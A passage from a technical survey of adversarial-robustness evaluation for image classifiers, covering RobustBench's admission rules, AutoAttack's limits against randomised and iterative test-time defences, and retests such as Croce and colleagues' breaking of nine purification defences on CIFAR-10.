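Researchers can treat a warning on the leaderboard as a reason to write a better attack. Croce and colleagues accept results from adaptive attacks and other external evaluations, and they run some adaptive attacks themselves when AutoAttack prints a warning. If any of these finds a lower accuracy than AutoAttack did, that figure goes in the leaderboard's column for the lowest known accuracy. They wanted the external attacks partly to discourage designers from building defences that resist AutoAttack in particular.

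Extra attacks barely lowered the scores of the top three CIFAR-10 models of 2021. Their designers had added a multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack, which reduced the scores from 66.58% to 66.56%, from 65.88% to 65.87% and from 64.64% to 64.58%. The largest drop corresponds to six images out of 10,000. All three models used forms of adversarial training, and the small drops suggest that AutoAttack was already close to the limit of what this kind of attack can do.

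The column with the lowest known accuracy depends on someone choosing to attack a model, the same weakness that Croce and colleagues had criticised in RobustML. If the two columns agree, several experts may have tried and failed to improve on AutoAttack, or nobody may have tried. Every model faces the same standard attacks, but an obscure one is less likely to face a serious adaptive attack.

### Do the rules bias research?

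RobustBench gives designers who want a high ranking a reason to choose methods that its rules admit. By 2021, other papers were already citing it for the state of the art. Its best entries for l-infinity and l2 attacks were all variants of adversarial training. If someone had built a randomised or iterative defence that was more robust, the leaderboard would not have shown it.

Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but argue that no standard evaluation has proved reliable for the excluded defences, so each would need a slow adaptive attack. They would rather have reliable scores than admit all defences and risk drastically overstating their robustness. They promise to lift the rules if reliable standard evaluations become available, and mention defences that adapt at test time as a possible next step.

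In the earlier workshop paper, they made a stronger claim, that they knew of no model in any excluded group that was competitively robust without a standard method such as adversarial training. In the later NeurIPS paper, they kept a claim of this kind only for defences with zero gradients, and they thanked the reviewers for helping to make the discussion of standard and adaptive attacks more balanced.

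Their reply is strongest for the gradient rule, since years of attacks had shown quantisation to be a poor defence and nobody had a standard way to choose a BPDA stand-in. The loop rule was also well justified in 2021, because AutoAttack could not handle a long loop.

The determinism rule is easier to dispute. AutoAttack already had a mode for randomised defences, and in 2020 Croce and Hein used it to measure lower accuracy than reported in all nine of their tests. They concluded that the suite was suitable for such defences too. But a score below the designers' own can still be far above the true accuracy, and in the RobustBench paper Croce and colleagues were more cautious about averaging. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues later found that most defences using random preprocessing lack enough randomness to withstand even ordinary attacks such as PGD. This finding makes it less likely that the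 rule excluded a strong defence of that kind, but it also suggests that a standard attack would often have exposed the weak ones.

The rules therefore make sense as long as people treat the leaderboard as a ranking of the defences it can test. It does not measure the robustness of the defences it excludes, and designers can still publish those with a careful adaptive evaluation. The project's introduction still gave the same three rules in early 2022. The most robust CIFAR-10 model it listed then had 66.56% accuracy under attack, about seven points lower than the leading model in April 2026.

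## Why randomised defences mislead a fixed suite

Random choices inside a defence cause two problems for a suite such as AutoAttack. The meaning of a robustness score depends on how the tester counts runs that give different labels for the same input. The attacks are also weaker, because each gradient and query result depends on a new random draw.

### Several kinds of accuracy

A single mistake on an allowed picture counts as a successful attack on a deterministic classifier. A randomised classifier can label the same picture differently on each draw, so let s(x′) be the probability that a fresh draw labels the picture x′ correctly. Testers can turn this probability into a score in at least three ways.

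Accuracy on one draw is the share of attacked pictures that the defence labels correctly when it runs once on each. It varies from run to run. Its long-run average is the expected accuracy, the mean of s over the attacked pictures. The attacker has to choose a picture before the defence makes its draw, so the worst case is

mean over the test pictures of [ min s(x′) over all x′ in B(x) ]

A majority vote runs the defence many times on the same picture and returns the most common label. With enough runs, the vote is right whenever the correct label is more probable than any other.

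Suppose an attack produces a picture that the defence labels correctly on 80% of random draws. The picture counts as 0.8 of a correct answer in the expected accuracy. It will fail a test that allows no errors in 20 tries about 99% of the time, since 0.8²⁰ is only 0.01. A vote over 21 draws is wrong about once in a thousand times, and a vote over 101 draws less than once in a billion, even if every error falls on the same wrong class. If the defence instead labelled a picture of a frog "frog" on 40% of draws and "truck" on 60%, the picture would still count as 0.4 of a correct answer in the expected accuracy, but a vote over many draws would almost always be wrong.

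When a defence is randomised, its measured accuracy under attack may no longer be an upper bound on its expected accuracy under attack. Suppose the defence mislabels an unaltered picture once in a thousand draws. An attack that makes 5,000 queries and stops at the first error will "break" this picture more than 99% of the time, even if it makes no meaningful change to it. Counting these chance errors as successful attacks underestimates the expected accuracy. The noise can also cause an attack to fail, which leads to an overestimate.

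*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) retested adversarial examples from an earlier attack on a randomised purification defence, using fresh random draws. Robust accuracy was substantially higher than first reported, so the original score was too low, as one would expect if some of the attack's successes had been luck.

Tests of purification defences have often run the defence just once on each finished picture. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, call this statistically invalid. That criticism is too harsh if the aim is only to estimate expected accuracy. With 1,000 pictures, each classified correctly on 80% of runs, one run per picture gives an accuracy estimate with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. But a single run can't show which pictures are vulnerable, or what happens when an attacker submits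 the same picture again.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly until the defence mislabels it. If the defence labels the picture correctly with probability s on each try, and its random draws are independent, it is correct N times in a row with probability sᴺ, which falls with every try unless s is 1. Fixing the random seed makes the classifier deterministic, so resubmitting the picture doesn't help the attacker. The two versions have the same expected accuracy on the first try, because the fixed seed was chosen at random. Lucas and colleagues checked this with 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture. The randomised classifier did worse than its fixed-seed version under repeated tries, even when each answer was a vote over 100 copies.

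The right measure depends on the threat model. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) count an attack as successful if any of N draws gives an error, usually with N = 10. This suits a login system that locks the account after a few failures. Kassis and colleagues object that someone sending spam can retry as often as they like. For a defence that answers by majority vote, counting single errors doesn't measure how often the final answer is wrong.

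### The noise in an averaged gradient

An attack has to find an adversarial image before anyone can count the defence's errors on it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws of the defence, which reduces the noise in the gradient but doesn't remove it. If the gradient for one input value has a standard deviation of σ between draws, the average of k independent draws has a standard deviation of σ/√k, so halving the noise takes four times as many draws.

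In the earlier example of a single pixel, the gradient was 3 on 30% of draws and −1 on the rest. Its average is 0.2, but its standard deviation is 1.8, nine times as large. PGD uses only the sign of the average, which comes out as follows:

| Draws averaged | Correct sign | Exactly zero | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 20 | 58% | 18% | 24% |
| 100 | 84% | 5% | 11% |

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, use a standard result from optimisation to show how noise slows an attack. For a smooth, convex problem, the remaining error after T steps is of the order of

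1/T + σ/√T

Without noise, taking a hundred times as many steps reduces the error by a factor of a hundred, but once the noise term dominates, it reduces the error by a factor of only ten. The formula is only a guide here, because attacking a neural network isn't a convex problem.

AutoAttack's randomised mode runs Auto-PGD with two losses for 100 steps each and averages the gradient over 20 random draws at every step, which takes 4,000 gradients per picture. Using 100 draws would take 20,000. Kassis and colleagues say this is slow partly because standard attack code, including AutoAttack's, processes the draws one after another. Processing the draws in parallel let them use up to 128 per step on CIFAR-10.

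Taking more random draws doesn't fix every problem with Auto-PGD. Whenever it reduces its step size, Auto-PGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Against a randomised defence, that high loss may be due to a lucky draw.

### Why random search suffers too

Square Attack depends on measuring whether each change to the picture helped. If a square lowers the correct class's lead by 0.02, but the lead varies by 0.5 from one random draw to the next, the comparison is little better than chance. When a reading happens to be unusually low, later changes that are useful may also fail to beat it.

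Croce and Hein modified Square Attack to accept a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the defence. To limit the computation, they reduced the iterations from 5,000 to 1,000. The attack therefore runs the network four times as often as the normal version but tries only a fifth as many changes.

A defence can exploit this weakness without changing any labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the class scores by a random factor at each query, so the same class still scores highest. The paper tests this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using a version of Square Attack that averages up to ten queries per iteration. The attack succeeded on almost 80% of pictures with one rival randomised defence and 70% with two others, but random scaling still cut its success rate by at least about 45%. The defence is meant only for attackers who can see nothing but scores, and it may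 be useful against them, but a white-box attacker can ignore the random factor.

Lucas and colleagues point out that noise of this kind also stops evaluators from using black-box attacks to check for masked gradients.

### AutoAttack's nine tests of 2020

Six of the nine evaluations in which Croce and Hein lowered the reported accuracy of a randomised defence used radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In per cent, the results were:

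| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five noisy networks | 51.48 | 45.56 |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 52.8 | 26.3 |
| ME-Net | 40.8 | 18.2 |
| Energy-based model, 10 refinement steps | 47.6 | 9.92 |
| Energy-based model, 1 step | 41.8 | 8.15 |
| Energy-based model, no steps | 19.8 | 6.36 |

The other three are the energy-based models, tested at 4/255. These models add noise to a picture and then adjust it to look more like the training data. Croce and Hein averaged the accuracy over five runs, so the table shows estimates of expected accuracy, not the chance of at least one error.

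The evidence that AutoAttack suits randomised defences is weaker than its nine successes suggest. For the energy-based models, Croce and Hein used the ordinary deterministic attacks on the version with no refinement steps, then reused the resulting images on the other two. Only three of the nine evaluations, the ensemble and the two ME-Nets, tested the averaged attacks. They didn't run Square Attack on ME-Net because it required too much computation. On the ensemble, Square Attack lowered accuracy from 82.39% to only 78.61%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered it to 48.81%.

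On ME-Net, the suite did about as well as the handwritten attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, which had reduced accuracy to 32% on the adversarially trained version and 15% on the other. The two groups may not have tested identical networks, but the results show that averaging 20 gradients can be enough to attack some defences effectively.

### A barrage of random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues found a much larger failure in BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a defence that applies many image transformations, such as blurring, cropping, added noise and colour changes, in random order and with random settings. Its designers had claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. They had attacked it with EOT and BPDA, training a small network to imitate each transformation.

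These stand-ins were poor. Each output pixel of the small network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so it couldn't imitate a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel picture much further. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and attacked it at radius 16/255. Accuracy under attack was 52.32% with the trained stand-ins, 36.49% with the identity function in place of every transformation, and 25.24% with exact gradients wherever they existed.

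They then tried to build the strongest defence of this type, using only transformations with exact gradients and tuning their settings automatically. The classifier averages its class probabilities over several randomly transformed copies. Accuracy under four conditions, in per cent, was:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12 | 89.04 |
| PGD with EOT | 33.83 | 70.79 |
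| Standard AutoAttack with 10-draw EOT | 61.13 | 85.46 |
| Tailored attack | 29.91 | 6.34 |

AutoAttack left the Imagenette defence with 79 points more accuracy than the tailored attack did. It was also weaker than plain PGD with EOT. Its mode for randomised defences was weaker still, leaving 88.62% accuracy, so it hardly affected the defence.

AutoAttack struggles against randomised defences partly because it usually stops working on a picture at the first misclassification, whereas it should continue until the defence mislabels the picture on most random draws. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore counted the attack as successful on any picture that the defence mislabelled even once during the attack. Even by this much easier test, the standard version of AutoAttack failed on 77.34% of pictures, so early stopping explains only part of the problem.

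The tailored attack made three changes. First, it averaged the raw class scores over the draws and maximised the highest wrong score minus the correct one. The usual EOT attack instead averages a separate cross-entropy loss for each draw. Second, it gave more weight to gradients through the network's skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. Third, it combined several momentum terms so that each step used many earlier gradients. The new loss and the gradient weighting both reduced the variance between draws. The defended model kept 51% accuracy when the attack used no momentum and 23% when it used only the new momentum scheme.

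Even this attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off. Adversarial training with a 50-step version barely helped on Imagenette, raising robust accuracy from 6.34% to 8.68%. On CIFAR-10 it raised robust accuracy from 29.91% to 41.30%, still below the 45.30% that adversarial training achieved without random transformations.

### When the randomness is too weak to matter

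A defence can also use random choices that hardly hinder an attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues retested five defences that others had broken with EOT, this time without averaging over random draws. PGD with a single draw per step still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images when it took more steps or smaller ones. It broke random resizing with 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack, and stochastic activation pruning with 500, compared with 5,000.

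Taking many small steps averages out some of the noise, because each step uses a new draw and the errors partly cancel. This works if most draws point the right way. It wouldn't help with the pixel in the earlier example, where seven draws out of ten point the wrong way. With stronger noise, averaging several draws at each step helps even when the total number of gradients stays the same. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet pictures and gave the attack 1,000 gradients for each. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of pictures when it took 100 steps with ten draws per step, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

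Gao and colleagues' results show that a successful attack with EOT is no evidence that EOT was needed to break the defence. The results don't justify using a fixed suite, though, because Gao and colleagues chose a suitable number of steps and step size for each defence, up to 40,000 steps in one case, while AutoAttack gives every defence 100 steps per run.

Adding more randomness makes the classifier make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, so designers train it on randomly transformed pictures. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. As the classifier becomes invariant to the transformations, meaning that they no longer change its answer, it behaves more like the undefended classifier.

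They prove this for a simple case with one input value and two equally common labels, +1 and −1. The input follows a normal distribution centred on its label with variance 1, and the classifier answers with the input's sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. For an attacker who can move the input by 0.5, and noise with a variance of 1, their formulas give:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive | Accuracy under attack |
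|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, large vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column. By that measure the noise helps, though the benefit shrinks with retraining and disappears with voting. But as a share of all inputs, accuracy under attack is lower with the noise than without it. The noise seems to help in the third column only because the defended model already gets many of the vulnerable inputs wrong before the attack, and the column excludes them.

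The same trade-off appeared on real pictures. With up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette, retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack then succeeded almost every time. Retraining also reduced the protection from Gaussian noise but didn't eliminate it.

### How many draws recent papers use

Recent evaluations show that a score can still depend heavily on the number of draws. *DRIFT* (2025) tests its defence, which uses random image filters, against attacks with 5, 10 and 20 draws per PGD step. At 8/255, going from 5 to 20 draws reduced accuracy by about 19 percentage points, and 6.34 of those points came from going from 10 to 20. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, the number AutoAttack's randomised mode uses.

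In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* claimed 76.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised defence, more than the best deterministic model on RobustBench had in April. The figure comes from PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and five draws per step. The designers also ran AutoAttack's randomised mode, Square Attack and transfer attacks. Accuracy fell smoothly from 79.80% at 10 steps to 76.10% at 100, which they took as a sign of informative gradients. But that test kept the number of draws at five, so it doesn't rule out the kind of drop that *DRIFT* found. The claim needs a test with many more draws, and preferably an attack by someone else.

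Some researchers doubt that averaging over random draws is the right approach. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the image changes that attacks had built for different fixed draws of a purification defence, and found an average correlation of only 0.08. It likens EOT to a transfer attack, in which an image built to fool the defence on some draws may or may not work on others. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that averaging over all draws mixes conflicting gradients, and they aim their attack at the draws that are easiest to fool. Targeting those draws makes sense if the attacker needs only one success in N tries. If the measure is expected accuracy, the attacker should optimise the average over draws, and a defence that no single change can fool on most draws is robust in that sense.

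Evaluators can also remove the randomness for testing. Lucas and colleagues used PGD to attack three randomised defences, each with a fixed seed and with fresh noise. An energy-based defence was almost equally robust either way, and so was a vote over five or more noisy copies. A diffusion purifier kept 67% accuracy with a fixed seed and 88% with fresh noise. They conclude that most of its robustness doesn't come from randomness, but the 21-point difference could be real protection or a failure of the attack.

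### Randomness that supports a proof

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, takes a vote over copies of an input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. It uses the noise to obtain a certificate, and it can abstain if the vote is too close.

A small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the vote shares can't change much either. Suppose the classifier gives the winning label with probability p under the noise, and p is above one half. Then no change with an l2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below

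R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another label win. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. The argument holds for any classifier and uses neither gradients nor attacks, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

The defence estimates p from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower limit in the formula, so a small chance of a false certificate remains. Kassis and colleagues object that certification can take thousands of copies per picture and covers only small l2 changes. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of 1.74, about four times the example's certified radius of 0.42. That radius guarantees safety only against l-infinity changes of up to about 2/255.

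The proof also requires fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues note that the certificate is invalid if the attacker knows a fixed seed, because the attacker can then tailor a picture to those noise patterns. In their tests, giving PGD the seed barely improved the attack once the vote used five copies, but this is a test of one attack, not a proof, and a better attack might exploit the seed.

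## Defences that run an optimisation when they classify, 2020 to 2022

RobustBench's third rule excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it. Researchers published many such defences from 2020 onwards, often with high scores. They usually call them adaptive test-time defences because the defences adjust to each input, a sense of "adaptive" unrelated to adaptive attacks.

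### Changing the picture or changing the network

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) divide iterative-inference defences into two designs. Input purification alters the image before passing it to a static classifier. Model adaptation instead alters the network, for example its weights or activations.

Closed-loop control, by Chen and colleagues, adapts the model. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker's change distorts the values inside a network more with each layer. They first fit a compressed description of the normal values in each layer. For each test picture, the defence then adds an offset to every layer and adjusts the offsets by gradient descent until the values fit that description.

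Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, purify the picture instead. They train a network to classify pictures and also to do a second task whose correct answer comes from the picture itself, such as telling whether someone has turned it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both tasks use the same internal features, so a change that spoils the classification should also raise the loss A on the second task. The defence can measure A without knowing the label, and lowers it by running PGD in reverse:

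δ ← δ − γ · sign(∇A)

Here δ is the change to the picture and γ is the step size. As in PGD, the loop clips δ to a fixed radius after every step. The defender doesn't know the attacker's radius, so the purifier tries several and keeps the smallest one that minimises A.

Croce and colleagues point out in their conference slides that a defence that adjusts to its input could leave clean pictures almost unchanged, preserving clean accuracy, and correct attacked ones according to the attack. Similar methods had already helped classifiers handle natural changes in the data. Researchers also hoped purification would avoid the heavy computation of adversarial training by moving some of the work to test time. But a low A doesn't guarantee a low classification loss. An attacker who knows about the loop can look for pictures that are still misclassified after it finishes.

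### What a loop does to an attack

To find such pictures with PGD, the attacker needs the gradient of the whole defence, including the loop. Suppose a purifier takes T plain gradient steps, x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = xₜ − η∇A(xₜ), starting from the attacker's picture x₀. The derivative of one step is the matrix

Jₜ = I − ηHₜ

where I is the identity and Hₜ contains the second derivatives of A at xₜ. Matrices of derivatives like Jₜ are called Jacobians. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

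J₀ · J₁ · … · J₍T−1₎ · ∇L(f(x_T), y)

With a single input value, each Jacobian is a number. Where A curves upwards, gradient descent draws nearby starting points together and the number may be 0.5, so forty steps multiply the gradient by about 10⁻¹². Where A curves downwards, descent drives nearby points apart. The number may then be 1.5, and forty steps multiply the gradient by about 10⁷.

Both products can be correct but useless. A factor of 10⁻¹² means tiny changes to the picture hardly affect where the loop ends, but a larger change within the permitted limit might send it into a different bowl. A factor of 10⁷ describes the loop only over distances far smaller than a PGD step. With thousands of input values, changes in some directions shrink while changes in others grow, and rounding errors swamp the shrunken ones.

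Many purifiers use only the sign of ∇A, as in the formula of Shi and colleagues. The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so the Jacobian of each step is the identity, except where values are clipped at the ends of the colour range. Software that differentiates the loop therefore returns the same gradient as BPDA with the identity function, and this gradient doesn't capture how the purifier changes direction in response to the attacker.

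A defence can also go without a proper test because running or attacking it takes too much computation. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values of every step, so a loop of 40 steps needs roughly 40 times the memory of one. *DRIFT* reports that its hardware had too little memory for full gradients through a diffusion purifier. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, a paper of October 2026, uses the identity function for a similar reason. It also leaves one rival purifier out of its adaptive tests because each run of that defence takes three diffusion passes.

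### Nine defences retested

Croce and colleagues attacked nine iterative-inference defences, seven that purify the input and two that adapt the model. Seven of the nine use an extra network, three involve randomness and one draws on additional pictures. All the results are for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, except that closed-loop control uses 2/255. Accuracies are in per cent, and cost is the time to classify a picture compared with the static model alone:

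| Defence | Reported | Retested | Static model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE (Kang) | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control (Chen) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Hedge Defense (Wu) | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries (Alfarra) | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Online purification (Shi) | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Manifold transformation (Qian) | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
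| AID-purifier (Hwang) | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Natural supervision (Mao) | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Score-based purification (Yoon) | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The "reported" figure for closed-loop control, 34.5%, comes from Croce and colleagues, who rebuilt the defence and repeated the designers' attack. The designers had claimed 50%.

None of the five defences built on an adversarially robust network made it more robust. Four scored lower than the network without the defence, and Croce and colleagues conclude that these defences weaken it. The evidence that they do harm is uneven, and much weaker than the evidence that they don't help. AID-purifier lowered the score by more than five points, but the defence of Mao and colleagues lowered it by only one, in a test on batches of 50 pictures instead of the original 512, which may have put that defence at a disadvantage. Hedge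 Defense lowered the score by two points on one network and made almost no difference on two others.

The other four defences started from networks with little or no robustness and added some. Score-based purification added the most, but the 33.7% it reached is well below what adversarial training achieves. AID-purifier also raised accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 10.5% to 25.0%, but the static network there was unusually weak, and standard adversarial training gives more than 40%.

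Every attack combined existing techniques, but no single attack worked best on all nine defences. For closed-loop control, Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack wasn't feasible, because it would have to drive all the offsets to zero and because the gradient of the loop was too hard to compute. But an attack doesn't need zero offsets, since the network can misclassify a picture with any offsets. Croce and colleagues let the loop finish, treated the resulting offsets as constants, and took the gradient of the final pass through the network. With this gradient, Chen and colleagues' own 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5% instead of 34.5%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

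### Anti-adversaries and the boundary that never moved

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed one of the simplest purifiers. An attack lowers the network's confidence in the correct label, so their defence raises its confidence before classifying. The network first predicts a label ŷ. The defence then takes two steps that make ŷ more probable,

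γ ← γ − 0.15 · sign(∇L(f(x + γ), ŷ))

and classifies x + γ. On the 0-to-1 colour scale, each step is almost five times as large as the attacker's whole limit of 8/255. Alfarra and colleagues reported that the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 19 points on average on CIFAR-10.

The defence has no access to the true label, so it reinforces whatever the network already predicts. If an attacker has made the network classify a frog as a truck, the defence raises the network's confidence in the truck label. Apart from rare numerical errors, the defended and undefended networks give every picture the same label, so they have the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy.

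AutoAttack's score rose because the defence hides how close a picture is to being misclassified. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 on the original picture and by 1 on a slightly altered one, so the attack is making progress. The defence may increase both leads to 30. The probability of the correct class then rounds to 1 in each case, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The increased leads also give a score-based method such as Square Attack very little information about the original ones.

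Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced the accuracy of both the defended and the static network to 66.6%. Adversarial examples made on the static network reduced both to 63.7%. The defence's designers had also tried label-only attacks and measured 86.0% accuracy for both networks, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%, which suggests those attacks had barely worked.

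Alfarra and colleagues knew that their layer only increases confidence in the existing prediction. They argued that the worst case may matter little in practice, because many commercial services reveal only a model's outputs, and that resistance to black-box attacks can be a reason to prefer one of two equally robust models. They also proved a result about SimBA, a simple score-based attack. If the defence undoes half of each step, SimBA needs up to twice as many queries, and if it undoes the whole step, SimBA never succeeds. However, the theorem only describes how fast one attack progresses, and RayS, which uses even less information than SimBA, can avoid the problem entirely.

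### Online purification and the images along the way

For the defence of Shi and colleagues, Croce and colleagues tested the version whose second task is consistency. It makes two altered copies of the picture, a₁(x) and a₂(x), and tries to bring their class scores together:

A(x) = ‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖

The defence takes five steps for each of eleven radii and keeps the result with the lowest A. With two copies per step, it needs 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification.

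The original evaluation already showed one of the 2018 signs of gradient masking, because the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method often did better than PGD. The designers got the reported 51.02% by running single-step attacks on the static network and then passing the resulting adversarial examples through the purifier. They also tried an adaptive attack on both the classification loss and A, and concluded that the defence withstood it.

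BPDA with the identity function would use the gradient ∇L(f(x_T), y) at the final purified image x_T. That gradient shows how to make this particular image look less like a frog, but the purifier may take another route once the attacker has changed the input. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over the images that the purifier produces along the way:

average of ∇L(f(xₜ), y) over the intermediate images x₁, …, x_T

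Using the average pushes the loop's whole path towards a misclassification, so the attack depends less on where the loop ends. The purifier takes 518 times as long to run as the static network, but accuracy with it was 3.7% after 1,000 iterations of Auto-PGD.

### Score-based purification and an unnecessary stand-in

Yoon and colleagues purify with a score network, which has learned to point from a noisy picture towards a more probable one. (This "score" is a direction in the space of pictures, unrelated to class scores.) The defence adds random noise ξ to the picture and takes ten steps in the direction s that the network gives:

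x₀ = x + ξ, and then xᵢ = x₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + α₍ᵢ₋₁₎ · s(x₍ᵢ₋₁₎)

The step sizes α vary with the picture. The defence does this for ten noisy copies and averages the class probabilities.

The designers' strongest attack left 69.71% accuracy. It combined PGD with EOT to handle the noise and BPDA to handle the loop, substituting the identity function for the loop in the backward pass. This substitution was unnecessary because the score network outputs the direction directly, so the loop is just ten ordinary forward passes through a differentiable network. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through all ten, treating the step sizes as constants and averaging each gradient over 200 random draws. With these gradients, ten steps of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 33.7%. The true accuracy may be well below that, since ten attack steps are very few.

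### Transferred attacks that were mostly clean pictures

Several design teams built adversarial examples on the static network and passed them through the full defence. This transfer attack takes little compute and is often useful, but AutoAttack's default settings make it misleading because the program returns the original picture if the static network already misclassifies it or if the attack finds no adversarial example.

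Suppose a static network classifies 850 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and AutoAttack breaks 300 of those. AutoAttack returns those 300 altered and the other 700 untouched, and the designers pass all 1,000 through their defence. The 550 pictures that survived the attack are still clean, so the defence classifies nearly all of them correctly and starts with about 55% accuracy, the same as the static network under attack. Every altered picture it repairs then looks like a gain over the static network.

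The defence can also repair many of the 300 easily, because AutoAttack stops as soon as a picture is misclassified and so leaves them just across the decision boundary, where a small correction brings them back. The defence might push some correctly classified pictures over the boundary if an attacker had first moved them close to it, but the test contains no such pictures.

Croce and colleagues corrected this by keeping, for every picture, the altered version with the highest loss, whether or not it had fooled the static network. The accuracies in per cent were:

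| Defence | Static model | AutoAttack's pictures | Highest-loss pictures | Lowest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Natural supervision | 59.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 58.4 |

When tested on AutoAttack's pictures, each defence appears to improve its network by at least six points. The corrected transfer attack alone removed the whole gain for the neural ODE. For the other two, Croce and colleagues also had to attack the defence itself. Hedge Defense takes 20 steps per picture, so they built their attack on a version that takes only five and then tested the resulting pictures on the full defence.

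Mao and colleagues' own figures suggested that AutoAttack was underperforming against their defence. They had measured accuracy of 67.79% under AutoAttack, 64.64% under 50-step PGD and 63.83% under an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, so it should have lowered accuracy at least as much as PGD did.

The same check lowered the score of the neural ODE model that RobustBench admitted. Kang and colleagues had claimed 71.28% robust accuracy for it under AutoAttack, compared with 66.56% for the static network it was built on. Transferring high-loss images to the model reduced its accuracy to 65.02%, and counting AutoAttack's successes as well reduced it to 64.20%, the figure on the leaderboard.

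### How to test a defence with a loop

Croce and colleagues recommend that evaluators of these defences should:

1. Transfer attacks from the static network and from other models, including altered pictures that failed to fool the model they came from.
2. Check with black-box attacks that the defence is more robust than the static network, using both Square Attack and a label-only attack such as RayS.
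3. Run strong gradient attacks on the full defence wherever possible, with several losses and restarts.
4. Use BPDA when those gradients fail, and try more than one stand-in, including gradients from intermediate images.
5. Average over random draws, or fix the random seed at each attack step.
6. Write an attack for the particular defence, and make sure that it does better than the attacks that ignore the defence.

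The adaptive attack on AID-purifier failed the last of these checks. It combined the classification loss with the output of the purifier's extra network, but was no stronger than an ordinary transfer attack. This more likely meant that the attack was poor, although its designers took it as evidence for the defence.

Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising and say that their results don't challenge the whole idea. They suggest that the defender's extra computation might even become an advantage if it forces still more computation on the attacker. This happens when the attacker has to run the optimisation loop at every step of the attack, but an attacker who can transfer adversarial examples from the static network doesn't have to run it at all. The advantage therefore depends on a defence that resists transfer, and even then the defender has to run the loop on every picture.

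*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) does the extra computation in advance instead of during classification. The method finds the directions in which the features in a trained network's last hidden layer vary most and matter most to each class, then projects the final layer's weights onto those directions. The network keeps the same size and speed. Since nothing changes during classification, the defence is static, and the usual gradient attacks work on it as they do on the original network.

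### Loops for CLIP, 2025 and 2026

Recent work on iterative-inference defences often concerns CLIP, a network that labels a picture by finding the closest caption, such as "a photo of a dog". This lets it handle classes it wasn't specifically trained on. Adversarial training takes a great deal of computation for a network of this size, so defences that need no retraining are attractive. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) still includes in its comparisons two of the nine defences from 2022, Hedge Defense and anti-adversaries.

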